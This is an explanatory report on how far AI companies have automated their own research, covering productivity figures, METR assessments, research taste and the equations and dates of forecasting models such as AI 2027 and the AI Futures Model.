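Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. An agent may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would write 100, and agents also do jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

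The second figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The poll covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which addresses the problem of extra work but not people's poor sense of their own speed. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR raised the same problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's risk report from February, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

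People can easily misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, because they have to imagine how long a task would have taken without it and they never find out. An afternoon when an agent did two days' work may also be easier to remember than the hours spent checking and redoing its output on other days.

*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) attributes the third figure to Anthropic's August risk report. It is by far the lowest, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from looking fast. It is also the most relevant to forecasts of automated AI research, because they are about the pace of research as a whole.

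The three figures can all be roughly right because faster coding shortens only part of a project. This is also why superhuman coders would only about halve the length of the attention project. If agents made its five weeks of coding and debugging four times as fast, the ten-week project would take 6.25 weeks, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Doubling the overall pace would require the same fourfold gain on two-thirds of the work.

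Anthropic and OpenAI both report bottlenecks of this kind. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff working with the models have come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power also grew a great deal, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

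An accidental experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how scarce computing power is. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, and research taste matters most when there isn't enough computing power to run them all.

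Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. This resembles Clark's argument that most progress in AI comes from routine work, but it isn't independent support for that argument, because Clark co-wrote Anthropic's piece. Anthropic's argument also assumes that people can direct many more projects and still choose them as carefully.

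### Who sets the research agenda

The companies agree about which work they have not handed over to AI. Anthropic finds large gaps in Claude's performance when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. It says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. In this report's terms, the first is research taste and the other two are in-project judgement. Poor in-project judgement was also the problem in the shadow evaluations, where one agent settled on a weak conclusion early and never reconsidered it.

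In May 2026, METR published an outside assessment of the risks from agents inside four leading AI laboratories during February and March. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

This result shows what laboratories delegate to models, which isn't the same as what models can do. A company might leave these decisions to people even if a model were slightly better at making them, because a bad research agenda can waste months of computing power and executives want to stay in control. People also had little reason to trust models with decisions this large, since nobody had tested them on any. At the 2026 pace of releases, the assessment is several model generations old, but OpenAI said in September that people still set its priorities, which suggests that little had changed there.

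### What outsiders can check

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It argues that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't enough to measure or forecast the trend.

Companies have reasons to overstate or understate how much of their AI research is automated. High figures attract customers, investors and staff, while low ones may reassure regulators. Anthropic also wants public support for slowing the development of frontier AI, and evidence of rapid automation helps it make that case. These incentives don't mean the figures are false, and both companies published caveats that weaken their headline claims. But outsiders can't see which measures a company calculated and chose not to publish.

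Independent evaluators with access to internal data could solve part of this problem. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

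METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. More openness would not have settled every question. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant overall.

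## How forecasting models treat coding and research taste

Outsiders see only some of what AI companies measure, so forecasters have to estimate many of the numbers in their models. These models are sets of equations that turn assumptions about coding, research taste and computing power into a rate of progress. AI 2027 treats taste as something AI still lacks once it can code, the AI Futures Model represents it as a number that rises over time, and a simpler model from METR leaves it out.

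### AI 2027: a coder, then a gap

The AI 2027 forecasts of April 2025 treat coding and research taste separately. For coding, Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in METR's time horizons. They estimated what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and at what success rate, and then when the trend would reach it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to turn the superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher without any help from AI or extra computing power. Their estimate depends on what the coder still lacks.

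| What the coder lacks | Probability | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Practice at research skills, no costlier to train than coding | 25% | 2 years |
| Practice at research skills, much costlier to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from far less data | 30% | About 5 years |

If there is a gap, their median estimate of its length was 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. The gap is shorter if the coder already has better research taste. In their central projection, Kokotajlo and Lifland put that taste at the 25th percentile of a leading company's researchers, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to be at least at the median.

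The coder would help with the work, so Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the human time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it. They assume the multiplier rises from 5 for the superhuman coder to 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. Four years of human work then take about five months. The median in their simulation was 0.3 years (just under four months), slightly shorter because it includes the cases with no gap.

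A multiplier of 5 can be plausible even though the attention project took about half as long with superhuman coders, because a company with such coders could also use its chips differently. It could give most of them to its most urgent project for a while, since that project would no longer leave them idle while people wrote code. It could also replace some experiments with smaller ones, catch bugs before they ruined a run, and test more variables at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a speed-up for each of these changes, lowered the result because identical copies share blind spots, and got a multiplier of 5.8.

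Extending the same method to the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417. The forecasters thought this was far too high and used 25, which fitted two survey-based estimates. They acknowledge that the high figure is also evidence against their multiplier of 5.

One of the surveys is also AI 2027's main source for the spread of talent. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for the choice of experiments alone. The sample is very small, and nobody has observed a company where all the researchers are as good as the best one, or where all are at the median.

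### Amdahl's law

Some critics of AI 2027 argued that such multipliers are impossible because parts of research will stay slow. Their argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the work that gets faster and $s$ is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does 80% of it ten times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other two hours remain, so the job takes 2 hours 48 minutes, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the job would still take two hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

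Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law limits how fast a company can carry out a fixed list of tasks, but a company with better taste would choose different tasks. Suppose AI makes experiments 3.6 times as fast, as in the example, and also picks experiments that are worth twice as much on average. Progress is then about 7 times as fast, although 20% of the work takes as long as before.

This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast depend on research taste. If AI automates only coding, Amdahl's law fully limits the multiplier. The multiplier can rise well above that limit only if AI systems choose experiments better than people do and much better experiments exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe they do, and think the best possible mind would be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments, because they see no sign that the best people are near a limit. They call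 part of this reasoning highly speculative.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single set of equations. Its developers, who include Kokotajlo and Lifland, had faulted the old coding forecast for leaving out the computing power that experiments need and for implicitly assuming that software improvements never get harder to find.

In the new model, AI takes over coding first. Progress depends on *effective compute*, which combines hardware and software:

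$$E=C\times S$$

$C$ is the computing power used to train a model, $S$ is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of each unit of that power, and $E$ is their product. If a company has twice as many chips and its methods need a third as much computing for the same result, $E$ is six times as high. As $E$ rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. The share grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few tasks are left.

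Coding affects progress through experiment throughput, $X$. Taste, $T$, in the wide sense that these forecasters use, is how much the company gets out of each experiment. The two multiply to give research effort, $R$:

$$R=T\times X$$

If better choices raise the share of useful runs from one in 20 to one in four, as in the earlier example, $T$ and $R$ both become five times as high, even though $X$ hasn't changed.

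Research effort then improves the software:

$$S'=S^{1-\beta}\times R$$

$S'$ is how fast $S$ is growing, and $\beta$ is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $S$ makes the meaning clearer:

$$\frac{S'}{S}=\frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, such as 100% a year. If $\beta$ were zero, a constant research effort would sustain that rate forever. The developers use a median value of about 0.315 for $\beta$. At that value, once software is 100 times as efficient, the company needs $100^{0.315}$, or about 4.3, times as much research effort to sustain the same growth rate.

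### Three deviations and nine

The model measures an AI's research taste in standard deviations from the average among people at the company. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and about one in 740 is more than three above.

An AI's position on this scale rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

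$$z=c+r\log_{10}E$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the AI is above the median researcher, $c$ sets the starting point, and $r$ is how many standard deviations the AI gains each time effective compute grows tenfold. Increasing effective compute from 10 to 100 units therefore adds as much to $z$ as increasing it from 100 to 1,000.

The value of taste grows exponentially with $z$. The model's default is that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. If we round 3.1 down to 3, the formula is

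$$T=3.7^{z/3}$$

| Deviations above the median | Value of taste | People this good or better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1 in 740 |
| 6 | 14 | 1 in a billion |
| 9 | 51 | 1 in 9 quintillion |

Every three deviations multiply the value by another 3.7, so nine are worth $3.7\times3.7\times3.7$, or about 50 times as much as median taste.

There is some evidence for this curve up to three deviations. In a survey of 12 people, each deviation was worth about as much near the top of the human range as in the middle, which is what an exponential curve implies. The developers put little weight on such a small survey. There is no evidence at nine deviations, because nobody has ever been that far from the median. The figure of 50 depends on the pattern among a few thousand researchers continuing three times as far as anyone can observe it.

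The model could overestimate the gains from better research taste. If one in four of a company's experiments is already useful, perfect selection would make only four times as many useful. To get 50 times the value, the AI would have to think of much more valuable experiments than anyone has considered. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but its developers had to guess that limit.

AIs replace the company's researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average taste of everyone left. This average rises slowly while AIs are replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI taste is better than nearly everyone's.

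### When taste improves itself

Better taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute, which further improves the AIs' taste. The developers call it a *taste-only singularity* when this loop alone keeps speeding up progress, even without more chips or further gains in coding.

Whether it happens depends on two numbers. Let $k$ be the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. With a fixed number of chips, $T$ is then proportional to $S^k$, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

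$$\frac{S^k}{S^{\beta}}=S^{k-\beta}$$

If $k$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as software improves. If $k$ is smaller, growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves.

The median values in the AI Futures Project's published calculation are $\beta=0.315$ and $k=0.248$. At these values, progress from taste alone would slow down, with each doubling of taste taking about 20% longer than the one before. But the developers are so unsure of both values that successive doublings still got faster in 38% of their simulations. In AI 2027, by comparison, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the previous one.

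Progress can still be rapid when $k$ is below $\beta$, because companies also keep buying chips and automating code. The full model includes that growth, so slower doublings from taste alone don't necessarily mean that progress stalls.

### Where the taste numbers come from

Very little of this is based on measurements of AI research taste. The developers estimated the spread of taste among human researchers from small surveys, and the speed at which AI taste improves from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures.

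Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that performance improves by one standard deviation for every tenfold increase in effective compute, based on comparisons of successive OpenAI models. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams taken by people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before on competitive programming and a mathematics contest, and each step probably used roughly ten times as much compute.

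By the formula above, one deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55, so a gain of one deviation per tenfold increase gives $k=\log_{10}1.55$, or about 0.19. That is below the model's median of 0.248 and well below 0.315, where the loop would start to accelerate. Those values correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 1.7 deviations per tenfold increase.

The gap between a fizzle and a runaway process is less than one standard deviation. The evidence comes from exams and contests with answer keys, and taste probably improves more slowly than exam scores because feedback on research choices is slower and scarcer. But companies have so far trained models mainly on tasks with known answers, and they might make quick gains once they start training taste directly.

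The starting point is also a guess. The developers pick a time horizon and assume that an AI with that horizon has a certain level of research taste. Kokotajlo says he would be somewhat more comfortable basing the guess on how much AI speeds up coding, if good data existed. As a check, he looked at the level of taste AIs have in the model when they make coding about ten times faster. It matched that of a median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him.

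Better data have appeared since. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe tenfold better taste as making the same progress with a tenth of the resources, and TasteVal measures almost the same thing on small problems. But choosing a growth rate for $T$ would be hard, because in TasteVal the computing that models save has doubled about five times as often as the quality of their final results. A forecaster could reasonably use either rate, and the two would produce very different forecasts.

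### METR's model without taste

METR's model of February 2026 grew out of the AI Futures Model. Its author thought the original's 33 parameters made it hard to understand and too sensitive to a few assumptions, so he built a version with eight. The central equation is

$$S'=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$, $S'$ and $\beta$ mean the same as before. $C$ is now the company's total computing power, $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much progress the company gets from more labour and more computing power.

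When AI automates a fraction $f$ of tasks, people move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task gets twice as many people if $f$ is 0.5 and 100 times as many if $f$ is 0.99. This is Amdahl's law with instant automation, because the overall speed-up approaches $1/(1-f)$ when the speed-up on automated tasks, $s$, is very large.

The exponent greatly reduces the benefit of automation. Near the middle of METR's range, $\alpha$ is about 0.2, and $100^{0.2}$ is about 2.5. With the same chips, a company that had automated 99% of its research tasks would therefore make progress only about two and a half times as fast. Most of the rapid growth in METR's simulations comes from companies buying more chips and from better software.

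The share of work automated, $f$, rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. In the middle of METR's range, a company needs about 17 times as much effective compute to go from automating 50% of the work to automating 73%.

The model has no separate variable for research taste. The author sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and ignores more advanced taste. On this view, an AI that can plan a week of coding would already have much of the ability needed to plan a week of experiments. The model can therefore represent agents that do all the engineering but choose poor experiments only by keeping $f$ below 100%.

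The model also can't represent AIs with better taste than any person. In the model, an AI that takes over choosing experiments saves human time but doesn't make the experiments more valuable. The author says progress after full automation could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made research much more efficient. His forecast is cautious in that respect, but it may be too optimistic in another, because the difficulty of automating taste doesn't slow the curve for $f$ unless the person choosing the parameters has allowed for it.

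Most of METR's inputs are educated guesses too. The author assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which implies that it made labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. His results depend most on $\beta$ and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Having fewer parameters makes the sources of uncertainty easier to see but doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty.

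### How much depends on the time horizon

METR's strongest objection to the AI Futures Model is about coding. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $q$ times as long as the previous one, then $n$ doublings take

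$$d\times\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

months, or simply $d\times n$ if $q=1$. Suppose an AI's horizon is four hours and the next doubling will take four months. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) or 100 working years (200,000 hours).

| Each doubling takes | One working month | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 17 months | 32 months |
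| The same time | 22 months | 62 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 27 months | 137 months |

The assumption makes a difference of less than a year if an automated coder needs a horizon of only a month, but almost nine years if it needs a horizon of 100 years. Nobody knows which horizon is enough, and Kokotajlo names both as possibilities.

The AI Futures Project defends the assumption that doublings get faster. It argues that if AIs will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. In the table's first row, infinitely many doublings take 40 months. This argument supports an eventual speedup but doesn't show when it would start. The developers also argue that METR's horizons are the best benchmark available for extrapolation, although Kokotajlo says he is nervous about relying on them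 so much.

The developers use the horizon to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and they set AI taste by its level with that much compute. If they choose the wrong horizon for coding, they will also be wrong about when AIs reach a given level of taste.

### How far computing power limits experiments

A company with unlimited free coding would still have a limited number of chips. The AI Futures Model represents this with a formula for experiment throughput:

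$$X=\left(aK^{\rho}+(1-a)W^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$K$ is the contribution of computing power for experiments and $W$ is the contribution of coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The weight on computing is $a$. The exponent $\rho$ determines how well one input can make up for the other, and the developers' median for $\rho$ is −0.155.

Because $\rho$ is negative, $W^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, so $X$ can't rise above a ceiling. Suppose $K$ and $W$ both start at 1 and $a$ is 0.7, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic. If the company gets 100 times as much coding labour, $W$ rises only to 10, because the model takes roughly the square root to allow for the difficulty of working in parallel. Throughput rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even infinite coding labour would raise it only by a factor of 10.

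The developers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is very wide, from 2 times to about 200 times. Near the low end, automated coding hardly matters and almost everything depends on research taste and chips, while near the high end coding alone could transform research.

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the same limit by asking researchers how fast they would make progress with a tenth of their computing power. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at the leading AI companies use more computing power. For a thirtieth of the computing power they used 22%. The formula in their notes gives 26%, but the error makes little difference. By this estimate, people who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress about seven times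 as fast.

METR's model has no such ceiling, so enough labour could in principle make up for any shortage of chips. Its author argues that this matters little in practice, because the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models.

Critics who think computing power drives most AI progress say that all these forecasts overstate how much labour contributes. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply by citing the survey answers about the best researchers and their very high pay. If computing were all that mattered, companies would have little reason to pay so much for talent. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could shift to kinds of research that need fewer chips. The argument from pay is reasonable, but it is based on companies whose computing power is growing quickly, so it is weaker evidence of how much good researchers could achieve if that growth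 stopped.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the company had enough computing power to train a model large enough to benefit from it. A very capable automated researcher could then find many good methods that the company couldn't use until it had more chips. The equation $E=C\times S$ leaves this out, because it counts any gain in software efficiency, $S$, in full at once, whatever the value of $C$.

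### Taste as one number

The AI Futures Model gives each AI a single level of research taste, but the tests described earlier suggest that taste is several separate skills. Claude Opus 5, for example, did well at choosing experiments when it received feedback but was close to chance at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer.

A single average for research taste can hide a weakness in one part of it. Suppose an agent picks experiments worth twice as much as a median researcher's, but misreads half of the results so badly that it learns nothing from them. Its overall taste, $T$, would be 1, equal to the median researcher's. If its choices became twice as good again, $T$ would rise to 2, but the agent would still misread half of its results. On a long project where each step builds on the last, it could do much worse than a person with a taste of 1. A model with one number for taste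 might predict an automated researcher years too early.

Averaging taste across a company causes a similar problem. In a company of 1,000 people, three exceptional researchers with a taste of 3.7 barely change the mean. But if they decide what the other 997 work on, their taste affects everything the company does. The developers agree that the mean is a poor choice and intended to replace it, but ran out of time. A more realistic version would have to track how much computing power each person and each AI controls. The model also doesn't allow for people and AIs having better taste together than separately, for example because they notice different mistakes.

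Research taste may depend on recent experience as well as general ability. Researchers learn what works by running experiments, and some of what they learn goes out of date as methods change. In the AI Futures Model, an AI's taste depends only on effective compute. If experience also matters, a company that runs more experiments would develop better taste in its people and perhaps in its AIs, which would make automated coding more valuable than the model implies. But if taste goes out of date quickly, faster progress would make it go out of date even sooner, which would weaken the feedback loop between taste and software progress.

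METR treats coding and taste as one skill, which avoids these questions. This would be a good approximation if planning an experiment were just a longer version of planning a program. The shadow evaluations are evidence against that, because the agents completed days of engineering work but couldn't tell when a research result was good enough.

### Feedback loops without a model of taste

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid having to say which skills matter. They ask whether a small improvement in AI leads to a further improvement at least as large, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If it does, progress speeds up by itself. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

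$$g\times u\times c>1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, $g$ is the proportional improvement in algorithms for a given proportional increase in research effort, and $c$ converts that improvement into index points.

They take $g$ to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that $c$ is about 6.5, which means a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if $u$ is more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

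No one has measured $u$ directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, together with the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to a little over half of another point, which leads to a still smaller gain, and the effect dies away.

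The conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself is plausible, but the margin is smaller than the figures suggest. Several inputs could change the result.

| Change in the assumptions | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Staff were really only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| All of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
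| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |

The last row uses another published estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Under that estimate, AI would be past the threshold unless research effort has also grown faster than they assume. It may have, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The staff estimate is also probably too high, and it came from people using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

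Cunningham and colleagues also cite Mythos Preview's 64% win rate against Anthropic's researchers as evidence for acceleration, but that figure covers only moments when the researcher was about to go off course.

Taste can affect $u$ even though the equation omits it. Cunningham and colleagues leave a model of taste for future work, but they mention lack of taste as one reason human labour could become a bottleneck. If agents can do only part of the research process, each further point on the index eventually adds less, and $u$ falls.

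Cunningham and colleagues do analyse a similar case, in which AI improves some algorithms but not others. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Further improvements to that stage can't bring the total below $50 million. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up, then slows once the stage that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. They expect AI to help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

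## Published dates for automated coding and automated research

Forecasters use models like these to estimate dates, usually after adjusting the results for whatever they think the model leaves out. The best-known date is 2027, from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during that year.

*AI 2027*'s authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect the milestone to come later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the authors, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. The others' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

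Since then the AI Futures Project has moved its dates back by several years and then forward again. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave new medians for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a 2027 arrival is slightly less likely than not. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028 (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

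| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date or probability | Requires research taste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2027 in the scenario | No |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 → April 2026 → August 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 → November 2027 | No |
| Lifland | December 2025 → April 2026 → August 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 → mid-2030 → January 2030 | No |
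| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | No |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
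| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | Not treated separately |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Some |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not specified |
| Respondents to the AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Yes |

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as wanting a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by then, but this doesn't specify who would choose the research. Clark's milestone requires some research taste because no person would choose the experiments, but he doubts it requires much.

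The single dates also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The AI Futures dates from August onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### What moved the dates

The first big revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because its developers now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The later dates came from changes to their model rather than from any new result about ideas or taste.

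In April 2026, the dates moved about a year and a half earlier, almost entirely because of coding. METR updated its time horizons, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change moves the date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project also pointed to Claude Code's revenue, which had reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release, and gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated research soon.

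By August, the forecasters considered *coding uplift* a better measure than time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 with an automated coder, and he thought the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030. His overall median, November 2027, also drew on time horizons, revenue and the full model.

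The August update contains the only revision based directly on evidence about taste. A then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research had found Claude Opus 5 about level with experts in research taste on verifiable tasks, much as TasteVal did. In response, Lifland raised his estimated rate of improvement in AI taste by about a tenth. He also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4 times. Kokotajlo did not change his estimates because they were already about as high or higher.

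These changes are small and mainly affect the time between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Halstead also took the result as a reason to expect automated coding sooner. He reasoned that if machines are closer to human taste than he had thought, they are probably closer to human coding ability too.

The forecasts from outside the AI Futures Project also rely little on evidence about research taste. Clark based his 60% estimate mostly on public benchmarks of coding and engineering, and METR based its 2032 date on estimates of software progress and of the share of research that AI can already do.

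### The November revision

The largest change came after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

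Lifland and colleagues had not expected a speed-up of this size so soon. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one year from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The November update instead put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

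Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
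| Uplift per benchmark point | How much each extra point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method takes the recent pace of AI progress and assumes that taste rises with it. Despite its name, it doesn't extend a series of taste measurements. The August evaluation gives the assumption some support, but the new information in November was about speed, and much of it came from tasks with clear answers.

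The last method infers taste from speed. In the simulations fast enough to match METR's estimate, AI usually had better taste by September 2026 than the forecasters had assumed. In the median case, it matched a median researcher. This inference is reasonable if the model is right about what makes progress fast, but a company can also speed up by running more experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is probably part of the explanation. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but the computing used for experiments is separate. If extra experiments explain much of the acceleration, the simulations overestimate AI's taste.

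The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.4, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of at most that much for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so there would have been much less reason to revise forecasts.

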